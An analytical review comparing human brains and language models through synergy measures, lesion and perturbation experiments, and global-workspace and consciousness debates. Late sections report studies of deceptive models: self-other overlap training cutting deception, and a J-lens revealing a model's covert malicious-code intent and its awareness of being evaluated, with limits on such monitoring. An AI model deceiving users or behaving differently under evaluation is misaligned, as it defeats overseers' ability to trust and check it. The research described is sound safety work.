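Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each question had a close variant with a different answer, such as "the key is" and "the keys are". They scored every neuron in the models' MLPs as

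importance = (activity on the original − activity on the variant) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity changes the model's preference for the right answer. A high score requires that the neuron both responds to the difference and influences the answer.

The researchers took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task. During a second task, they replaced these neurons' activity with the activity that the variant of the second task would have produced. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 per cent when they were in different domains.

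| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Number of tasks | Average loss on other tasks in the domain | Average loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks within a domain. Many of those tasks are closely related, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words. If each domain counts equally, the average loss is about 19 per cent within domains and 2.4 per cent across them. The difference is still large and appears in every domain.

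Each domain's neurons serve as a control for the others, and they are much better controls than random units because the researchers chose them in the same way and in the same proportion. Neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle-to-late layers, so depth cannot easily explain the difference, although some language neurons also lie in early layers. Han and colleagues found similar results whether they replaced activity with zero or with its average. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed no separation between the three kinds of reasoning.

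Disturbing the language neurons hardly affected reasoning. This result resembles aphasia more than the result of AlKhamissi and colleagues does. The two studies differed in which units they used, how they selected them and how much damage they did. Neurons that matter for choosing between "is" and "are" may not be needed to read a question. The finding that language can fail while reasoning survives therefore depends on what researchers count as damage to language.

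Han and colleagues perturbed only the models. They took the four domains from earlier research on brain networks, and they acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested against brain responses. Evidence from aphasia makes it plausible that brains and models both separate language from formal reasoning. For the split between physical and social reasoning, the study's comparison with the brain relies on imaging. The results do not show that the corresponding parts use the same mechanism, because the steps inside each group of neurons remain unknown.

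### Changing a model's match with the brain

Researchers can also alter how well a model predicts brain activity and then test its abilities. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, attached a small predictor of fMRI responses to BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model. They trained the predictor to do well and changed the language model to make the predictor's task harder, while they kept training the model on ordinary word prediction. The brain data came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read stories from a radio programme.

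The control models had the same training, but with the fMRI images shuffled so that they no longer corresponded to the text. The researchers compared pairs of models only where prediction of brain activity had fallen significantly and word prediction had not. Across more than 200 language datasets, the models that had lost their match with the brain did worse, especially on meaning and grammar. The result was weaker for GPT-2. It narrowly missed significance on the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match.

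Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language tasks. Word meanings are an obvious candidate, since they account for much of the success of encoding models. Removing them would harm a model whether or not they also predicted brain activity. The shuffled images control for the training procedure but not for this loss of information, because the text can predict little about them, so the training has little to remove. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of other information about the text that does not help to predict brain activity.

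The study also counts how often one model significantly outperforms another, which does not show how much performance is lost. Its intervention shows that the removed information has a functional role in the models. The brain recordings were made without any perturbation, so evidence for a functional role in the brain has to come from other work.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, changed the models in the other direction. They used prompts or extra training to turn each of three models into six specialists, in areas including numbers, space and social life. For each area, they ranked the six specialists by how well they predicted activity in an associated brain region. A score of 0 is chance, and 2.5 means the matching specialist always comes first. All 18 combinations of model, method and dataset scored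 above 0, 12 of them significantly.

Five sets of control models had changes unrelated to these areas, such as prompts about repairing typewriters or training on pirate English, and they did not show a comparable match. But the researchers had chosen some settings by searching for those that worked well. When they ran the same search with the specialists' labels shuffled, the average score was 0.31, compared with 0.55 for the correct labels. The difference was significant (p = 0.0002), but much of the raw score could come from the search. The experiment shows that changing a model's content can selectively change its resemblance to brain regions, but not what the model's units or the brain regions do with that content.

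### Using the same test on both sides

A 2025 study in *Nature* by Zhang, Hong and colleagues found shared activity between the brains of interacting mice and between interacting artificial agents. Disrupting the components behind this activity in the agents reduced their social behaviour. This supports a functional role for the shared activity in the agents, but the comparison with the mice is only between patterns of activity. A matched experiment would also disrupt the corresponding activity in the mice. In both mice and agents, it would compare the effect with that of disrupting equally strong activity that the partners do not share.

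Experiments in which two cues conflict have a clearer common scale. Suppose a person judges where a ball landed from its image and its sound, and the typical errors of the two cues are σ₁ and σ₂. An ideal observer gives the image the weight

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the errors are 1 centimetre for the image and 2 for the sound, the image gets a weight of 0.8 and the sound 0.2. If an experimenter secretly moves the sound 10 centimetres to the right, the answer should shift by 2 centimetres. Blurring the image until its error is also 2 centimetres should increase the shift to 5 centimetres.

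*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) applied this method from human psychology to six models that process text and images and to two robot controllers. As one cue became more reliable, the models that still used both cues relied on it more, as people do. But the weight they gave that cue rose only 11 to 82 per cent as steeply as it would for an ideal observer. One robot controller followed its instruction in 97 per cent of trials when only the instruction identified the task. When the scene's layout also identified the task, the controller never followed a conflicting instruction.

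Researchers give people and models the same kind of perturbation and compare both with a rule they wrote in advance. This can reveal differences as well as similarities. It can support only the claim that the whole systems partly share a functional role, because it does not identify which parts combine the cues.

### A matched test of synergy

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues predict that stimulating the synergistic core of the human brain would impair people's ability to transfer a learned rule to a new context, but not their ability to perform the learned task. They have not shown this separation in their own models, where the damage lowered mathematics scores but the test did not distinguish using a familiar rule from transferring it. Researchers could look for the separation in both brains and models using matched interventions.

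People and models could learn to answer "yes" when the first and last symbols in a string of four are the same. They would then apply the rule to new strings of familiar symbols, which tests performance, and to strings of symbols that never appeared in training, which tests transfer. Researchers should make both tests equally difficult, so that undamaged people and models score about 80 per cent on each.

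The damage should come after learning, which is a reason to teach the model the rule through extra training rather than through examples in its prompt. A model that depends on examples has to process them again for each question, so damage would interfere with learning the rule as well as using it.

Before causing any damage, the researchers would use separate recordings to choose which units to target. They would scan each person and record the model as it read other texts, then apply the same measure of synergy to both sets of recordings. The measure should already have passed the controls for smooth signals and for the choice of redundancy function. Otherwise, the experiment might test the effect of damaging predictable units rather than synergistic ones.

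Equal damage requires a common scale, because the strength of a magnetic pulse has no natural equivalent in a language model. One option is to measure how much the damage changes a unit's own responses. Let r₀ be the correlation between the unit's responses to the same inputs on two undamaged runs, and r₁ the correlation between an undamaged run and a damaged one. The damage is then

d = 1 − (r₁ / r₀)²

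If the damage adds independent noise, d is the share of the damaged unit's variance that comes from that noise. In a language model that reads a fixed text, r₀ is 1, but in a person it might be 0.6 because brain responses vary from run to run. A perturbation that lowers the person's correlation from 0.6 to 0.5 gives d = 0.31. To match it, the researchers would add enough noise to an attention head to lower its correlation from 1 to 0.83. Correlation does not change if damage weakens every response by the same proportion, so they should also report the change in response size.

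The control units should have lower synergy but resemble the core in position, connectivity and activity. In a model, these would be heads in the same layers with similar output sizes and a similar influence on later layers. In a brain, they would be regions at a similar stage between sensory and association cortex, with similarly strong connections and signals. There may be few such regions, because high synergy is concentrated in association cortex. If so, researchers could compare more and less synergistic regions within association cortex, just as they would compare heads within a layer. The effect would probably be smaller but easier to interpret.

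Suppose damage to the core lowers performance on the familiar task from 80 to 76 per cent and transfer from 80 to 62, while damage to the controls lowers them to 76 and 74. Transfer then falls 14 points more than performance after core damage, but only 2 points more after control damage. The synergy hypothesis predicts a difference of this kind, which is 12 points here. Before the experiment, the researchers would publish the list of units, the level of damage and the smallest effect that counts, perhaps 5 points. They would also set a limit on how far performance on the familiar task may fall. They would report no effect only if the margin of error excluded effects of 5 points or more.

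### What each result would mean

In this table, a "specific effect" means that damaging the core impairs transfer more than damaging the controls does, but largely spares the familiar task.

| People | Language models | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Specific effect | Specific effect | Synergistic units have a similar role in transferring this rule |
| No specific effect | Specific effect | The units have this role in models, but the parallel with the brain fails |
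| Specific effect | No specific effect | The units have this role in brains, and the models share only the pattern |
| Core damage harms both parts equally, and more than control damage | The same | The core matters in general, but not for transfer in particular |
| Core and control damage impair transfer equally | The same | Transfer is easy to disrupt, and synergy does not explain why |
| Control damage impairs transfer more | The same | The result contradicts the hypothesis |
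| No measurable effect of any damage | The same | The damage may be too weak, or other units may compensate |

The fifth result is a real possibility for language models, because the existing synergy ablations did not match heads for depth.

Even the first result would show a shared role but not a shared mechanism. High-synergy regions in people might hold the rule in memory, while high-synergy heads in a model might compare the positions of matching symbols, and damage to either could prevent transfer. To compare mechanisms, researchers would have to identify the intermediate steps in each system, change one step at a time and check whether the same errors follow. This matters because, as the microprocessor experiments show, a transistor can be necessary for a game without doing anything specific to that game.

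If only the models show the effect, researchers would need to recheck the brain experiment before concluding that brains differ from models. Small disturbances across many regions might together have an effect that disturbing one region does not. The researchers could repeat the test at several levels of damage, which would also show whether transfer deteriorates faster in one system than the other.

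### What is possible in people

Researchers cannot ethically damage a healthy person's brain, so they rely on temporary disruption, or on injuries and operations that happen for other reasons. Transcranial magnetic stimulation can disrupt activity temporarily, using a coil against the scalp to induce brief electric currents in the cortex. It mainly reaches areas near the surface, and its effects can spread to connected regions. The coil also clicks and may make muscles twitch, so the control condition should be active stimulation of another site. A small risk of seizures limits the dose and excludes some volunteers.

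The amount of damage is a larger obstacle. In their mathematics test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disturbed a quarter of the heads. A quarter of the 232 regions in the main human synergy map is 58 regions, some of them deep in the brain. If a coil disturbs two regions, that is less than 1 per cent of the map. The matched test would then have to disturb only two or three heads in a model with 300, and the effects might be too small to detect in either system.

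The number of trials is more manageable. If each person completes 100 trials for each combination of damage (core or control) and measure (performance or transfer), with accuracy near 75 per cent, chance alone gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points in one person's result. Averaging over 30 people reduces this to about 1.6 points. Differences between people would add to the uncertainty, but an effect of 5 points could still be detectable.

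Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes inside their brains for several days while doctors locate the source of their seizures. If they agree, researchers can sometimes stimulate the brain through these electrodes, which reach deeper and are more precise than a coil. Doctors choose the electrode sites for medical reasons, so the electrodes may not cover a suitable pair of high- and low-synergy sites. Researchers must also make sure patients do not feel that their treatment depends on taking part.

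Planned brain surgery allows scans and tests before and after tissue is removed, so researchers can choose the units and register a prediction in advance. But the tissue is usually diseased and may already have lost its normal function. Surgeons also try to spare areas essential for language or movement, so few cases involve damage to those areas.

Stroke studies can include larger groups of patients with more extensive damage. Most patients have no suitable scan from before the stroke, so researchers would have to use maps of healthy people's brains to estimate which damaged regions had high synergy. Stroke damage also follows the territory of a blood vessel and often affects neighbouring regions together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Consent needs particular care when a patient has difficulty understanding language.

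Recovery complicates all evidence from lasting damage. Han and colleagues cite people who lost a whole hemisphere to surgery early in life and still developed close to normal cognitive abilities. Missing tissue may therefore normally contribute to an ability even when the ability is preserved without it. A language model whose weights stay fixed after damage cannot relearn, so it is most fairly compared with people tested soon after the damage. People who have had time to recover are better compared with a model that researchers allow to retrain.

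*Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* compares activity inside four language models with resting brain activity in people with aphasia, but it does not match the patients' brain damage with damage to the models. The researchers assumed that the models' activity after generating an answer was comparable to the brain at rest. Similarity found this way would show only that the models and brains share a pattern of activity. To test whether the pattern plays the same role in both, researchers would have to damage the models and compare the resulting errors with the patients' errors.

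Experiments on monkeys allow more control because researchers can temporarily silence a small region with cooling or drugs, measure the change in activity directly, and test the same animal again after it recovers. Researchers have already mapped synergy in the macaque brain, but the map differs from the human one in prefrontal cortex. The experiment might therefore have to target different regions from those that matter most to the claim about people. Its scientific value would also have to justify the harm to the animals.

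## Inferences about artificial agents, and inferences back to the brain

Nobody has yet run a matched test of synergy in people and language models, but researchers have already drawn conclusions from the resemblance. Some conclusions are about the intelligence or consciousness of AI systems, some are about how these systems behave in groups, and some are about people, based on findings from language models.

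### Intelligence

When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call synergistic processing "a fundamental property of intelligence", they rely on four premises:

1. In the human brain, synergy is highest in regions far from sensory input and motor output.
2. In language models, it is highest in the middle layers.
3. Brains and language models developed this arrangement independently.
4. Both developed it because intelligence requires it.

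Even if the measurements are sound, the last premise is weak. Brains and language models share much more than intelligence, and two cases of convergence cannot show which shared feature matters. For example, dolphins and sharks evolved streamlined bodies separately, and both eat fish. Someone who knew only these two animals might conclude that eating fish requires a streamlined body, but herons eat fish without one, and basking sharks have one but eat plankton.

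The best argument for the premise is that the pattern appears only with training and involves components that matter to performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues add that it occurs in both attention heads and experts, and they take this as a sign that it is computationally necessary. But training changes almost everything about a model, so the pattern's appearance with training doesn't show that it is specific to intelligence either.

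A better comparison would use trained systems that are not intelligent. Researchers could train transformers to copy their input, to forecast electricity demand or to predict text whose words are in random order. If these also had synergistic middle layers, the pattern would be a feature of trained transformers in general. The premise also implies that every intelligent system has the pattern, so researchers should look for it in crows, octopuses and language models that are not transformers.

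Synergy can be useful even in very simple systems that are not intelligent. Networks of twenty neurons need synergistic neurons to compute exclusive-or. Riedl and Rosas also cite work on reservoir computers, which are networks with fixed internal connections where training changes only the output. These networks evolved towards synergistic dynamics and benefited from them. These results support the more modest claim that synergy helps systems predict or combine inputs, which intelligent systems often need to do.

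Language models may also not be fully independent of human brains, because they learn from text that people wrote. Some of their organisation may reflect the structure of human language. A model trained on weather records or protein sequences would be more independent.

The two findings are not independent either. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took the measure and ranking from the 2022 brain study, and three of that study's authors, Luppi, Mediano and Rosas, also worked on the language-model study. Reusing the method has an advantage, since the researchers did not design the formula to find a core in language models. But they knew what pattern to look for when they adapted it, so the language-model result is best treated as one test of an idea from brain research.

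### Two meanings of "workspace"

Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel in the brain. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which makes it available for speech, planning and other purposes. In their 2024 study of anaesthesia and brain injury, Luppi and colleagues proposed that the brain's high-synergy regions form this workspace.

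Their results only partly fit the theory. All the regions that lost integrated information in both the anaesthetised volunteers and the patients were "gateways" in the default mode network. The theory gives a major role to the lateral prefrontal cortex, which Luppi and colleagues classed as a "broadcaster", but integrated information there increased overall when people lost consciousness. The increases varied with the method of analysis, while the main decreases did not. Luppi and colleagues say they do not claim that synergy or integrated information causes consciousness or is identical to it.

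In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for a workspace in a different way. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes brain activity as "consciously accessible" if people can describe it, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning. The researchers looked for activity with similar uses in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

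They began with what a model is disposed to say. At each position in a text, a transformer maintains a vector that every layer reads and updates. The researchers calculated how a small change to this vector at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and E is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. They then applied the model's last step, which converts a final vector into scores for words. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates words the model is generally disposed to say from words that happen to come next in one text. The "J-space" is the activity that a small number of these word directions can represent.

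These representations affected much more than speech. When the model had to work out how many legs an animal has, replacing "ant" with "spider" in the J-space changed its answer from 6 to 8. When it read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space directions hardly affected tasks such as classifying sentiment, but reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, like the one global workspace theory describes.

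The two studies use "workspace" for quite different things:

| | Luppi and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs to the workspace | Brain regions | Directions in the model's activity |
| How the researchers identified it | High synergy relative to redundancy at rest | Average effect on what the model may say |
| What they know about its contents | Nothing, because the volunteers had no task | Words associated with the activity |
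| What broadcasting means | A region has redundant links with many networks | Many later components can read the same direction |
| How they studied its role | Anaesthesia and brain injury | Replacing or removing chosen contents |
| What they do not claim | That synergy causes consciousness or is identical to it | That the model reproduces the brain's whole workspace architecture |

Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless cite the synergistic core as a possible partial observation of the same structure. The reasoning is that synergy peaks in the middle layers and the J-space acts as a workspace only in intermediate layers, so the two methods may have detected the same structure. But similar depth is weak evidence for this, because the workspace layers run from about a third of the way through the model almost to the end, and nearly anything that peaks in the middle will fall among them.

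This step has some support, because the start of the workspace layers appears to be a real boundary. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors for two country names in different proportions and inserted the mixture into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the model's activity shifted gradually as the proportions changed. From about the layer where the workspace begins, the activity stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This measurement did not use the J-lens, so the boundary is not merely a product of that method, but the measurement did not involve synergy either.

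They also measured how often the top-ranked word in the J-lens list stayed the same at nearby positions in the text. This was close to chance in early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell back towards chance in the last ones. The high synergy in the middle layers might therefore simply reflect slowly changing signals, which can have high persistent synergy without interacting. The measurement makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it tracked words rather than the lengths of attention heads' outputs.

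Researchers could settle much of this by using both methods on one model. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that carry J-space information especially well. If the synergistic core and the J-space belong to the same structure, those heads should also rank higher on synergy than other heads in the same layer.

### From a workspace to consciousness

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects three outside commentaries that Anthropic invited. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, were largely favourable. They argue that information is conscious when it enters a global workspace and that nothing more is needed. Since Claude appears to have something close to such a workspace, they conclude that it has many of the features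 functionalists would count as signs of some degree of consciousness.

The most contested premise of this argument is that nothing more is needed. Its best defence is that people can usually report and use what they experience, so a full account of how information becomes available may leave nothing else to explain. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that those who insist on a further ingredient rely on a hidden form of dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate.

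In the second commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues reply that scientists developed these theories to distinguish conscious from unconscious states in people. Such theories can omit conditions that people always meet, such as having a living body. Similarly, a mechanic who studies why some cars in a garage fail to start might conclude that a car needs a charged battery, without mentioning the engine, because all the cars have one. A charged battery on a bench meets the mechanic's condition, but it is not a working car.

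Butlin and colleagues also question whether the J-space is a workspace. They distinguish a set of representations that the model can report and reason with, a unified stream of such representations, and a workspace that connects specialised modules. They find strong evidence for the set, but not enough for the stream or the full workspace. Their doubt is partly because the J-lens, which researchers used to find the J-space, selects directions that affect what the model says. We should expect such directions to have unusually wide effects, even if each works through a separate mechanism.

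Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B and accepts that models have a kind of working memory for the intermediate steps of a calculation. He takes no firm view on whether this memory resembles a global workspace, and says the paper did little to change his mind about consciousness in models. His replication is independent evidence for the J-space, but it does not bear on the comparison with the brain.

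Because a transformer has no spontaneous activity, even Dehaene and Naccache say it cannot reproduce the signs of consciousness that researchers find in resting brains and that anaesthesia disrupts. The brain evidence on synergy and consciousness comes from this kind of activity. Dehaene and Naccache also doubt that removing the J-space would resemble sleep or coma, because the model lacks the brainstem mechanisms that keep animals awake. This weakens the parallel that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues draw between damaging a model's synergistic core and anaesthetising a person.

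The models' descriptions of experience do not resolve the question. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, the larger Claude models still described their own processing fluently, but more mechanically and with less mention of feeling. The same change appeared when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, which a model could do without having experiences.

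Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain, but think the findings should modestly raise our estimate of the probability that the models do. None of the commentaries bases its conclusion on synergy.

### Coordination between agents

Researchers have also measured synergy between separate AI agents. Riedl and Rosas describe experiments by Riedl in which language-model agents worked in groups of ten. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or what the others had guessed, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

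Some groups received only the basic instructions. In others, each agent also had a persona, and in a third set, the agents had instructions to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl tested for synergy in all three conditions. One of his measures compares how well the group's error V predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses X predict it:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

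A positive value means that the group's current error predicts its future error better than the sum of the individual guesses' separate predictions. The measure was significantly above zero, as was a measure based on pairs of agents.

But Ψ can be positive even if the agents ignore one another. Suppose ten independent agents make guesses that behave like the smooth signal in the earlier example, where each value is 0.8 times the last one plus new Gaussian noise. The total of their guesses then carries 0.51 nats of information about the next total. Each agent's guess carries about 0.033 nats about the next total, or 0.33 summed over all ten, so Ψ is about 0.18. A positive Ψ should therefore be compared with the Ψ of unconnected agents whose guesses are just as predictable. Riedl and Rosas report that the results held up against a null model designed to account for this.

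The basic groups already showed strong synergy, so the instruction to think about others did not create it. The instruction most clearly affected total stability, a measure of how much information groups of three agents carry about the future. Total stability was indistinguishable from zero in the other two conditions and much higher with the instruction (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). The combination of synergy and redundancy predicted how well a group did (p = 0.014), but neither did alone. This makes sense for the task, because the agents need to pursue the same total without all making the same correction.

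The results support the claim that a short instruction can change how agents coordinate. They do not show what happened inside the language models, because Riedl measured the agents' guesses and the group's error. Riedl and Rosas go further in a conjecture that connects three kinds of evidence:

- Language models use particular attention heads to combine information when characters in a story have different beliefs.
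- Agents coordinate differently when they have instructions to think about one another.
- People who are better at understanding other minds gain more from working with an AI system, although they do no better alone.

They infer from these that thinking about another mind shifts all these systems towards synergistic processing. They predict that messages from people who are good at thinking about other minds will activate a model's synergistic core more than messages from other people.

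The weakest premise is that the three cases involve the same process. "Synergy" refers to information from different sources about different targets in the three cases, so an increase in one does not imply an increase in another. In defence of the conjecture, Riedl and Rosas argue that information decomposition is useful because it applies across such different systems, and they offer a prediction that could turn out to be false. To test it fairly, researchers would have to match the messages for length, clarity and topic, because people who are good at understanding others may simply write better instructions.

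Their other four conjectures concern language models more generally:

| Observation | Conjectured explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Some networks memorise their training examples and much later suddenly learn the general rule | They switch from redundant to synergistic representations | Synergy rises abruptly when the network learns the rule |
| Models pass hard exams but fail some easy puzzles | The puzzles require them to combine separate facts | Failures depend on how much the model must combine, not on how hard people find the task |
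| Writing out intermediate steps helps models to reason | The written steps replace some of the synergy inside the model | Reasoning models need less internal synergy for each token |
| Models do worse when a user spreads instructions over several messages | They do not process all the information jointly | The loss is greatest on tasks that require synergy |

Gurnee and colleagues report a result related to the conjecture about written steps. Suppressing the J-space harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They suggest that the model can keep intermediate results on the page instead of in its workspace. They did not measure synergy, so the result supports the idea that the model moves work onto the page, but not the explanation based on information decomposition.

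To test the conjecture about puzzles, researchers need a way to measure how much synergy a task requires before they run a model on it. Otherwise, they could explain any failure afterwards by saying that the task required more synergy than it seemed to.

### Honesty training inspired by empathy

A method inspired by the brain can change a model's behaviour even if the comparison with the brain is wrong. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They drew on research into empathy, including brain-imaging studies in which some of the same regions respond when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. They reasoned that to deceive someone, an AI system has to represent that person differently from itself, so reducing the difference might reduce deception.

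Researchers gave language models pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else, and trained each model to make its internal activity on the two prompts more alike. In the main test, a burglar asks the model which room to enter, and the model can protect an expensive object by sending him to the wrong room. After training, deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, from 100 to 9.3 per cent in a Gemma model with 27 billion, and from 100 to 2.7 per cent in a model with 78 billion.

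To infer empathy from these results, one would have to argue that overlap produces empathy in people, that training increases overlap in models, and that the models deceive less because they have acquired something like empathy. The last step is the weakest. A trained model may send the burglar to the expensive object because it now answers questions about him as it would about itself. That would lower the rate of deception in this scenario without any concern for the burglar. It could also make the model worse at tasks that depend on distinguishing other people's knowledge or aims from its own.

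The strongest argument for the empathy interpretation is that it led to the training method, which then had the predicted effect. But a false or doubtful idea can also lead to a useful method. Dropout, which Proca and colleagues used in their small networks, was partly inspired by a theory about why sexual reproduction evolved, and it works whether or not that theory is correct. To find out whether overlap itself reduces deception, researchers could train a second group of models to give honest answers in the same scenario, then compare both groups in quite different situations where they could deceive.

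### Synergy and the detection of deception

None of the synergy studies of language models described so far tried to detect a model's goals or whether it was deceiving anyone. The measure is also poorly suited to this, because it does not depend on what the information is about. If one network correctly reports whether two coins match and another always reports the opposite, the coins carry one bit of synergy about each network's answer. The measure is therefore the same for the honest network and the dishonest one.

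Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using versions of the measure that give a value for each token, which could show when a model combines information from several components. Researchers would still need another method to find out what information it combined and for what purpose.

The J-lens can sometimes provide that. It revealed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, when the model's visible behaviour was unremarkable. In other tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" indicated that a model recognised it was being evaluated. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the J-lens is not enough to monitor a model, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, and some plans may not correspond to any single word.

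### Predictions for the brain

The comparison can also suggest experiments on people. Researchers can use it this way without first assuming that brains and models work alike, as long as they count a failed prediction as evidence against the comparison. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues make four predictions, which differ in how easily they could be proved wrong.

| Prediction | Already known? | What would count against it |
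|---|---|---|
| People acquire the synergistic core during development | Partly; they cite preliminary evidence | Newborns already have the adult pattern |
| Stimulating the core impairs the transfer of a rule to a new context, but not the use of the rule itself | No | Stimulation impairs both equally, or has the same effect elsewhere |
| The core is especially vulnerable to brain disease | Largely; they cite evidence from two kinds of dementia | High synergy does not help to predict which regions deteriorate |
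| Synergistic circuits change more during reinforcement learning than during supervised learning | No | They change equally in both |

The developmental prediction comes from the gradual appearance of the core in Pythia-1B during training. But that model began with random weights, while genes and earlier activity have already shaped the wiring of a baby's brain. If the core were present at birth, defenders could reply that evolution had done the equivalent of the training, which would make the prediction hard to refute. Even if the prediction held, it would be weak support, because association cortex matures late and many of its other properties probably change during childhood. The prediction would be more informative if it specified an age, or an ability that should develop along with the core.

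The transfer prediction is the most valuable of the four because it describes an effect nobody has reported and specifies what should remain intact.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues support the prediction about disease by citing clinical reports of frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal and temporal lobes, and the loss of synapses in Alzheimer's disease. Down and colleagues have since found lower synergy in people with Alzheimer's dementia. This fits the prediction but does not show that the disease damages the most synergistic regions first. Other diseases mainly affect different parts of the brain. Motor neurone disease, for example, destroys cells that control movement, and motor regions rank low on synergy.

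The prediction also relies on synergistic information being fragile, but that fragility does not make the cells that carry the information more likely to become diseased. If two people each know half of a password, the password is easy to lose, but neither person is more likely to fall ill. A stricter test would use maps of healthy brains to predict where tissue loss begins and check whether synergy improves the prediction after accounting for energy use and the number of connections.

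The prediction about learning does not follow directly from the experiment behind it, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half of the heads at a time and did not report which heads change most when all of them can learn. Researchers could check this in a language model before scanning anyone, by training all the heads at once with each method and measuring how much each head's weights change. If the synergistic heads did not change more under reinforcement learning, the model would give no reason to expect such a difference in people.
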